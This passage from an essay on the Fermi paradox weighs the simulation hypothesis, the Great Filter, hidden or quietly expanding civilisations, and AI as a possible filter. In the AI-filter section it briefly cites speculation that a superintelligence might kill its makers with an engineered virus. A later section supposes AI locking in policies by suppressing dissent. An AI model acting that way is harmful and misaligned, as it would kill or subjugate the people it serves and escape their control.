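The builders can avoid the problem of the wall if we are inside a computer along with the sky. This is the simulation hypothesis. Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument for it starts from what a technologically mature, or "posthuman", civilisation could do with its computers. It could run ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of its own evolutionary history, detailed enough to contain conscious people. As Bostrom (2025) explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, at least one of three propositions must then be true:

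1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it becomes posthuman.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let *p* be the share of civilisations that reach the stage of running ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If every history, real or simulated, contains about the same number of people, the fraction of all people who are simulated is:

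f = pN / (pN + 1)

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *N* is 1,000. Out of 100 civilisations, one runs simulations and produces 1,000 simulated histories, alongside 100 real ones. The simulated fraction is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. If *N* is a million, it rises to 0.9999. The fraction stays small only if *pN* is small, meaning that very few civilisations reach the stage (the first proposition) or that those that do run hardly any simulations (the second). If neither is true, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and Bostrom concludes that we should think we probably are too.

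One objection is that none of these simulations may exist yet. We could be the original generation, whose descendants will create all the simulated people. Bostrom agrees that this is possible but questions how likely it is, since nobody, real or simulated, can tell which generation they belong to. If everyone guessed that they came first, almost everyone would be wrong.

The reply is convincing if the simulations will be made, but the objector can doubt that they will. The astronomer David Kipping took this doubt into account in a 2020 calculation, quoted by Universe Today, and found that the probability that we are simulated is below 50 percent, approaching 50 percent as the number of simulations becomes infinite. This limit follows if there is an even chance that nobody ever runs such simulations. In that case we are certainly real, so even infinitely many simulations in the other case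 cannot raise the total probability above one half. Kipping adds that if humanity began to produce such simulations, the odds would shift sharply towards our being simulated.

Kipping's result does not refute Bostrom's three-way argument, which leaves open how much confidence to place in each proposition. Bostrom gives the third a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a number. His argument also requires that a computer can produce conscious experience, and no calculation of the number of simulations can establish that.

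Another objection is that a simulated person has no reason to trust evidence about computers, since that evidence is simulated too. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true, and if we are not, the evidence is genuine and the argument holds.

### Could anyone run it?

Physicists have tried to settle whether we live in a simulation by estimating the resources it would need. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) started from limits on information and energy, as Baxter had, and considered three cases.

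Simulating the whole visible universe down to the Planck scale, the length at which current theories of space break down, would take more energy than the universe contains. For a simulation of only the Earth in the same detail, storing the starting conditions alone would require turning all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy. The simulators would then need roughly as much energy again for every time step.

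Vazza's estimate for the Earth is far more pessimistic than Baxter's, by which a type III civilisation could fake a sphere reaching well beyond Neptune. The difference probably comes from how much information each counts. Vazza assumes the simulation needs the maximum that the physical bound allows, although real matter seems to hold much less.

His third case is a lower-resolution Earth, simulated only down to the scales that our experiments can probe. He set the resolution using high-energy neutrinos, which can pass through the whole planet before the IceCube detector at the South Pole registers them. Storing this version would take only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. But even on a black hole, the most powerful computer that physics seems to allow, simulating one second of the Earth's history would take geological epochs.

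Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) replied in the same journal that Vazza had refuted something Bostrom never proposed. Their essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, points out that Bostrom had already called simulating the entire universe at the quantum level infeasible without radically new physics. His simulators only have to keep people from noticing anything wrong, so they can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. For the neutrinos, they would need to produce plausible readings at IceCube, but not calculate each particle's journey through the planet.

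Vazza considers such a simulation of experience only briefly. He argues that once many people performed experiments, keeping their experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating a planet. Edge and Brown call this an assertion rather than an argument. They are right that he does not prove it, but he has a point. Bostrom himself made an exception for devices that exploit unobserved microscopic processes to produce results we can check, and simulators can leave out less as we build more of these devices.

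Vazza accepts that simulators living under different physics could also escape his limits. His conclusion, quoted by IFLScience, rules out only simulators in a universe exactly like ours, including our own descendants. He also searched for physical constants that would make the simulation feasible and found some, but they differ from ours by many orders of magnitude. If the simulators' physical laws are entirely different, he considers the simulation hypothesis untestable even in theory. He suggests that conscious beings inside the arcade game *Pac-Man* could likewise never deduce that gravity or a third dimension exists.

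Ćirković notes that agents from outside our realm, who are not bound by our local physics, could technically qualify as supernatural to us, even if they obey deeper laws of their own. The hypothesis would then be in tension with naturalism as well as realism. Appealing to such agents would also weaken the link between the simulators and our descendants, at least if our descendants have to build their computers under the laws we know.

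Other physicists have looked for flaws in the simulation itself. Silas Beane and colleagues proposed that if the simulators divide space into a cubic grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might arrive unevenly from different directions. Bostrom replies that human physicists already use improved grids that remove such effects, and that a uniform grid across the whole universe would be absurdly wasteful. Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed in 2017 that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some journalists reported this as proof that we are not simulated. Bostrom answers that the simulators could use quantum computers, or produce plausible results without calculating all the physics. Popular Science reports that mathematicians have also argued from theorems and quantum theory that a simulated universe is impossible in principle. Such an argument could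 apply even to simulators with unlimited energy, but it too has to show that they must reproduce all of physics rather than only what people observe.

Bostrom thinks the simulators could also edit the memory of anyone who noticed a fault, or restart the simulation from an earlier point. Almost no experiment could therefore refute the hypothesis, and a failure to find flaws is little evidence against it. Positive evidence is easier to imagine. For example, the simulators could make a window appear in front of us with a message saying that we are simulated. Evidence against Bostrom's first two propositions would also indirectly support the third.

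### Would a simulation explain the silence?

Ćirković thinks it is trivial to see how a simulation answers Fermi's question. Extraterrestrials are probably beyond the simulation's scope, just as other stars are left out of a present-day model of the Sun's interior. If distant planets exist only as a few numbers in a computer, nothing can evolve on them, so their great number and age give us no reason to expect extraterrestrials.

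The simulation hypothesis resolves the Fermi paradox only if the simulators left out extraterrestrials. In an ancestor-simulation, the simulators are our descendants, or people very like them, reproducing their own past. If the copy is faithful, our sky is empty because the original sky was empty. The paradox then remains unsolved in the original world, because the simulation doesn't explain why the humans there saw no extraterrestrials.

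Perhaps the original sky was full of signals and the simulators removed them, to save computing power or to see what would happen. This would explain the silence, but our history would have departed from theirs by the time their astronomers noticed the signals. Bostrom allows for variations on the simulators' history, but his argument gives no reason to expect this particular one.

The simulators might instead be extraterrestrials who invented us and gave us an empty universe. In that case others do exist, but we cannot see them because they are outside our world. Bostrom's original argument lends much less support to this version, because it starts from what our descendants might do. The version with the best independent argument, in which our descendants run the simulation, therefore explains the silence least well.

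### Artificial laws and artificial universes

The universe in Stanisław Lem's "New Cosmogony", from *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), is partly artificial but has no false sky and no computer outside it. Ćirković (2021) places the book among Lem's imaginary forewords, introductions and book reviews. Broderick quotes a definition from *The Great Silence* in which Lem's ancient civilisations, the Players, have spread their information processing through the environment at so low a level that we take it for the laws of physics. They also plan to change those laws to bring about new stages of cosmic evolution.

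The Players go undetected without needing to deceive anyone, because we are looking for an object or signal that stands out from its natural background, and they have become part of that background.

If the oldest civilisations, the Players, have rewritten the laws of physics, that would explain why we don't notice them, but not why we see no younger civilisations. A civilisation ten million years ahead of us would have had time to cross the galaxy, but might still be far from able to rewrite physics. To resolve the Fermi paradox, the Players would have to prevent such civilisations from arising or from becoming visible. A change in the laws of nature over time might count as evidence for the Players, although physicists would first look for a deeper law that explained the change.

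In the Peer Hypothesis, our cosmic domain has an artificial origin: a supercivilisation made it as an experiment. Webb mentions a speculative physical basis for such an experiment. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that black holes produce new universes with slightly different physical constants, and others have extended the idea to suggest that a civilisation might have created ours.

Our peers, the domain's other inhabitants, live among the stars we see and, unlike Lem's Players, have no power over natural law. They are about as advanced as we are, so they would be hard to notice from thousands of light years away. The hypothesis thus drops the expectation that most civilisations are much older than humanity, but it needs an experimenter to explain why they all started so close together in time. If they keep developing, their technology should become easier to see and our telescopes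 should improve, so the silence should end.

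## What hidden civilisations mean for the Great Filter and for AI

The silence is bad news for humanity if it means civilisations die before they can spread. If they are hiding instead, we can infer much less from it about our own prospects.

### Hanson's argument

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) set out the pessimistic reading. His argument has four premises:

1. Life spreads into any niche it can reach. A few willing colonists are enough, even if everyone else stays at home.
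2. Interstellar travel is feasible for a civilisation somewhat more advanced than ours.
3. Colonists on that scale would visibly change the places they settled, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors.
4. Nothing we see looks as if anyone has changed it in this way.

Hanson concludes that none of the billion trillion stars in our past light cone has produced a lasting, visible expansion. Something must make the path from dead matter to such an expansion extremely improbable, which he calls the Great Filter. The path runs from a suitable star system through reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains and our present stage to colonisation. A filter is early if it lies behind us, at a step such as the origin of life, and late if it lies ahead. The easier it was to get this far, the more of the filter must still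 be ahead of us.

Hanson thinks most of the Great Filter is probably early. He counts roughly nine hard biological steps and adds two more, getting the right kind of planet and not destroying ourselves soon. If one candidate in a hundred passes each of the eleven steps, only one in 10²² passes them all, which is enough to explain why 10²¹ stars look empty.

Solipsist hypotheses mostly challenge the fourth premise, or the step from it to an empty universe. In the zoo hypothesis, somebody prevents us from seeing the changes. In the planetarium hypothesis, the sky we observe is fake. A simulation may contain no other planets where life could have failed, in which case there are no failures for a filter to explain.

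Hanson found that the zoo hypothesis requires more than a small nature reserve. We would notice if colonists had transformed most of the nearby stars and left only ours alone. Even a reserve the size of the Milky Way would make our galaxy look different from its neighbours, and it doesn't. The hypothesis therefore requires a "common zoo", in which somebody has set aside nearly all the matter we can see. Its keepers would have to stop every dissenter, even though a single star might provide enough energy for one to send an intermittent signal that we could detect from across the universe.

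### Why life on Mars would be bad news

We can't judge how hard the early steps were from how quickly they happened on Earth. Hanson compares them to five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within one hour. The three hardest take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost every attempt fails. But in the rare successes, each of these three takes only about 0.20 to 0.24 hours. Observers exist only where all the steps succeeded in time, so life's early start on Earth is weak evidence that life starts easily.

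If life arose independently on Mars, its origin is probably not very difficult, and we lose one of the best candidates for an early filter. Hanson made this point about the possible fossils that scientists reported in a Martian meteorite in 1996. Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2008 essay, in which he hoped that Mars would be sterile. Complex fossils would be worse news than simple ones, because they would suggest that more of our past steps were easy. We would learn little, however, if rocks had carried life from one planet to the other.

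The argument also relies on Copernicanism, the assumption that we are typical. If we are, whatever silenced the others should apply to us too. Ćirković wrote in 2009 that the correct answer to the paradox is certain to tell us something about humanity's future.

Concealment makes the bad news less bad, because perhaps no filter stopped the other civilisations. We can illustrate how much less with invented probabilities: 0.6 for an early filter at the origin of life, 0.3 for a late filter and 0.1 for concealment. All three predict silence, so the silence doesn't favour any of them. Suppose we then find independent life on Mars, which is ten times less likely under the early filter than under the other two. To update, we multiply 0.6 by one tenth and rescale the three numbers so they add up to one.

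| Explanation | Before | After finding life on Mars | After, if we had left out concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 60% | 13% | 17% |
| Late filter | 30% | 65% | 83% |
| Concealment | 10% | 22% | – |

The probability of a late filter still more than doubles, but it ends up 18 percentage points lower than if we had ignored concealment. The probability of concealment also more than doubles, although nobody has found direct evidence of it.

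These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If half of the early filter lies at a later step that we have already passed, such as complex cells, life on Mars is not evidence against that half, and the final probability of a late filter is only 41 percent. The example also favours concealment, which is mostly a soft solution. If there were only a one in ten chance that every hidden civilisation kept to the policy, the final probability would be about 3 percent for concealment and 81 percent for a late filter. But a late filter also has to stop nearly every civilisation, so its probability may need a similar discount.

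### Would hidden neighbours be reassuring?

If other civilisations are hiding, at least some survive for a long time with advanced technology. But those that have kept themselves secret for so long may not let us become powerful enough to expose them. Humanity might then survive without ever expanding, which in Hanson's terms would also be a late filter.

Simulators would have more direct control. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it could choose when our world ends. Our survival would depend on the simulation's purpose, which we don't know.

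We also should not expect hidden civilisations to contact us soon. Döbler (2022), in *Where will they be*, describes a "Fermi constraint", by which a reason that explains why extraterrestrials have not contacted us so far usually makes future contact unlikely too. Their motives might change, but if motives change easily, it is harder to explain why no civilisation's motives have changed already.

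### Quiet expansion

The quiet expansionist model of 2024 describes hidden keepers on the largest scale. It is an alternative to the "grabby aliens" model of Hanson and colleagues, in which expanding civilisations visibly transform the space they occupy and prevent new life from emerging there. Quiet expansionists spread just as far without visible changes, so they could be here already. They allow new civilisations to emerge but stop them from becoming rivals.

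A civilisation might stay hidden for several reasons. Spreading itself thinly may make it easier to avoid internal conflict. It may want to study newcomers, or worry about attracting an enemy. Silence could also be a stable compromise between powers, much as states generally don't invade international waters because they expect a coalition to push them out. Hidden civilisations might also have motives we can't imagine, although that explanation could account for almost any observation.

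The model faces the familiar problem that all civilisations must share the same motive. One reply is that a quiet majority could hunt down a small group of defectors. Another is that the first civilisation to expand could impose silence on later ones throughout a region perhaps a billion light years across, while some other regions could still contain visible expanders. This eases the problem, but Forgan's objection about distance still applies, since even at the speed of light the first civilisation would need 500 million years to get from the centre of such a region to its edge.

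The more unusual argument for the model comes from counting observers. Visible expanders prevent civilisations like ours from emerging, while quiet ones allow them, so quiet expansion leaves many more observers in our position. How much this matters depends on which rule we use to reason from our own existence:

- The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats the fact that you exist as evidence for each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies.
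- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the relevant group of observers who actually exist.

Suppose two universes seem equally likely at first. In one, quiet expansionists leave room for 1,000 civilisations like ours, and in the other, visible expanders leave room for 10. Under SIA, the quiet universe becomes 100 times more likely than the other. Under SSA, the two remain equally likely if the relevant group contains only civilisations like ours, since both universes have some. But if a single universe has both kinds of territory, then under SSA we are probably in the quiet part, because most civilisations like ours are there.

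SIA also favours quiet expansion, possibly by orders of magnitude, over a universe in which advanced civilisations are too rare ever to meet. But arguments of this kind are hard to assess, and some theories are incompatible with SIA. The comparison covers only a few simple models, so it doesn't show that quiet expansion is likely in absolute terms. SIA would even more strongly favour a hypothesis with more people like us, such as one with vast numbers of simulations.

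Hanson and colleagues also argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early in cosmic history. Visible expanders would explain this because they set a deadline after which no new civilisation can emerge, but it isn't clear that quiet expanders would set one. A defender of the quiet model can answer that humanity may not be early, depending on which stars can support life, or that quiet expanders might impose a deadline later.

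### Perhaps nothing needs explaining

The Great Filter and hidden civilisations are rival explanations for a silence that may not be surprising. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses as known numbers.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the effect of uncertainty with a toy model in which nine conditions must all hold for a civilisation to arise at a star. If each has a probability of exactly 0.1, on average one star in a billion produces a civilisation, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100. The chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we know only that each probability lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21 percent. The average probability is still 0.1, but a few very low values are enough to make civilisations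 extremely rare.

Sandberg and his colleagues then randomly combined published values for each factor in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The average result was 53 million civilisations, but 30 percent of the combinations gave fewer than one. In about 10 percent, the number was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. Published estimates probably understate the uncertainty, since given what we know about chemistry, the probability that life begins on a suitable planet could lie anywhere in a range of 200 orders of magnitude or more.

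This removes the main reason for proposing hidden civilisations and weakens the case for a late filter. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord say the paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. Finding life on Mars would undercut part of their result by ruling out the lowest probabilities for the origin of life, but a lot of uncertainty would remain about later steps, such as the move from life based on RNA to a genetic system like ours. Someone who accepts SIA would also resist their conclusion, because SIA gives less weight to universes with few observers.

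### AI as a late filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI ends civilisations before they spread. AI advances much faster than space travel, so he expects a typical civilisation to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, while it still lives on one planet. Rival powers might hand their weapons to AI and start a nuclear war by accident. Or the superintelligence might find its makers a nuisance and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. Settlements on other planets could survive such a disaster and learn from it, but they would not exist yet.

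Garrett estimates that civilisations remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, a new civilisation appears in the galaxy about once a century, so only one or two exist at any time. That would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

But a superintelligence that kills its makers survives them and could expand in their place. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) takes this objection from Hanson, who wrote that the disaster ahead of us cannot be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". The more confident we are in a late filter, the less we should expect an expanding AI to destroy us. Conversely, if civilisations like ours usually produce such an AI, there can't have been many of them, and most of the filter must be behind us. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* reaches a similar conclusion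 from the possibility that AI is easy to build.

None of this means AI is safe. Intelligent life might be extremely rare and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving the AI it builds.

Garrett acknowledges that a postbiological (machine) civilisation would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence for a filter. But AI can be that filter only if the machines also die, stay at home or escape our notice.

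### What happened to the machines?

Nuclear war could destroy the machines along with their makers, but this explanation works less well for a superintelligence that wins. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests a gentler ending, in which falling birth rates gradually reduce a civilisation's population to zero and its machines stop working once nobody is left to use them. Dougan assumes that the machines remain tools because they never become conscious, and infers from the empty sky that machines cannot become conscious. The inference is weak because a self-replicating probe needs instructions and raw materials but does not obviously need consciousness.

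The machines might instead see no reason to leave. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) tentatively suggests that super-AIs with plentiful resources and little risk of death might not reproduce to very high densities. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will leave complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in building a galactic empire if the main motives are prestige and romance.

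In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) replies to both Garrett and Popov. He agrees that AI might abandon prestige projects, but doubts that every AI would refuse to make backups of its civilisation. Once machines can mine, build and repair in space by themselves, backups require few resources. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one hundredth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the solar energy that reaches a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours.

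Ivliev reasons that sending probes is worthwhile if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilisation with no backup, *V* is the value of its survival and *c* is the cost. The formula leaves out the chance that the probes fail as a backup, and any danger they pose to their makers. Carl Sagan and William Newman had warned that self-replicating probes could get out of control and infect the galaxy. Ivliev expects careful civilisations to limit replication, and his argument requires only that some of them find the risk acceptable.

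He concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever developed such an industry. By his rough guess, humanity is 50 to 200 years from developing one, so the filter he describes could be just ahead of us. It can't come much later. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter that takes effect after a civilisation has developed self-replicating probes does not explain the silence, because the probes can carry on without their makers.

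Finally, the machines may exist without our noticing. Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian of science, argued in 2003 that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where cultural evolution replaced most biological intelligence with artificial intelligence long ago. Anyone searching for creatures like ourselves would then be looking for the wrong thing.

Garrett himself has moved in this direction. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he suggests that advanced civilisations may be abundant and long-lived but detectable only briefly, because they soon replace any technology that we could recognise. He calculates the length of this detection window as:

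τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

Here K_min is the technological level at which we can first detect a civilisation, K_max is the level at which we no longer can, and α is its rate of progress. Garrett assumes that K_max is a million times K_min, which is about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 100 years, a civilisation is detectable for about 2,000 years. If technology doubles every year, as Garrett thinks it might under a self-improving superintelligence, the civilisation is detectable for only about 20 years.

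Garrett's "transcendence filter" is much happier than his earlier one because it doesn't require anyone to die. It can explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why nobody has settled the Solar System. Garrett also recommends searching for the waste heat of huge structures, which would make little sense if advanced civilisations left no lasting traces.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that we may see no traces of AI because it spreads everywhere as a thin, distributed network and avoids detectable activity as a waste of resources. Such machines would not be hiding from us, so they would not need to agree on how to treat us. But they would all have to find visible projects wasteful, and Ivliev thinks even quiet expansion should have left some small artefacts in or near the Solar System.

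### One policy for a billion years

If the machines do try to hide, they may be better at it than biological civilisations. A taboo that living settlers must renew every century has millions of chances to fail. AI could keep the same goal indefinitely, or enforce it on everyone else. Bostrom, discussing the near future on Earth, thinks AI might make it possible for the first time to lock in one outlook permanently and globally, for example by automatically detecting and suppressing dissent.

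An AI that locks in a civilisation's policy would help that civilisation stay hidden, but it does much less to make separate civilisations agree. Civilisations out of one another's reach, as in Forgan's models, would each lock in whatever policy they started with, and that policy could be expansion, which an AI can also sustain for a billion years if it can hide for that long.

Bostrom suggests ways civilisations might agree anyway. Societies with AI advisers might converge on shared values as they advance. Even when civilisations fail to give AI the goals they intended, nearly all of these failures might produce the same goal. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that such assumptions about the motives of superintelligences and extraterrestrials need better grounding.

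### Building superintelligence under a cosmic host

Bostrom's interest in agreement comes from his view that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. They need not be near us, since an infinite universe or a multiverse would almost certainly contain some. The host may have norms, and Bostrom argues that we would have moral and self-interested reasons to respect them. He therefore thinks we should design any superintelligence we build to be a good cosmic citizen, which cooperates with the host instead of insisting on human wishes at any cost.

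The host might even want us to build a superintelligence. If the host can't reach our region, a superintelligence here could work out the host's norms and follow them far better than we can. Bostrom infers that the host would probably dislike delays that make us much more likely never to build one, but might welcome a short pause to make the AI safer. The host might also prefer an AI that is satisfied with modest resources. Most humans would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred, and an AI with similar preferences would be easier to bargain with.

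Other hidden powers, such as quiet expansionists who prevent rivals from emerging, might want to stop humans from building superintelligence. Bostrom also mentions simulations that run only until somebody inside builds superintelligence. If we live in one, building it would end our world. We have no evidence about which of these powers exist, if any, so their supposed wishes give us little guidance on whether to build superintelligence or how fast.
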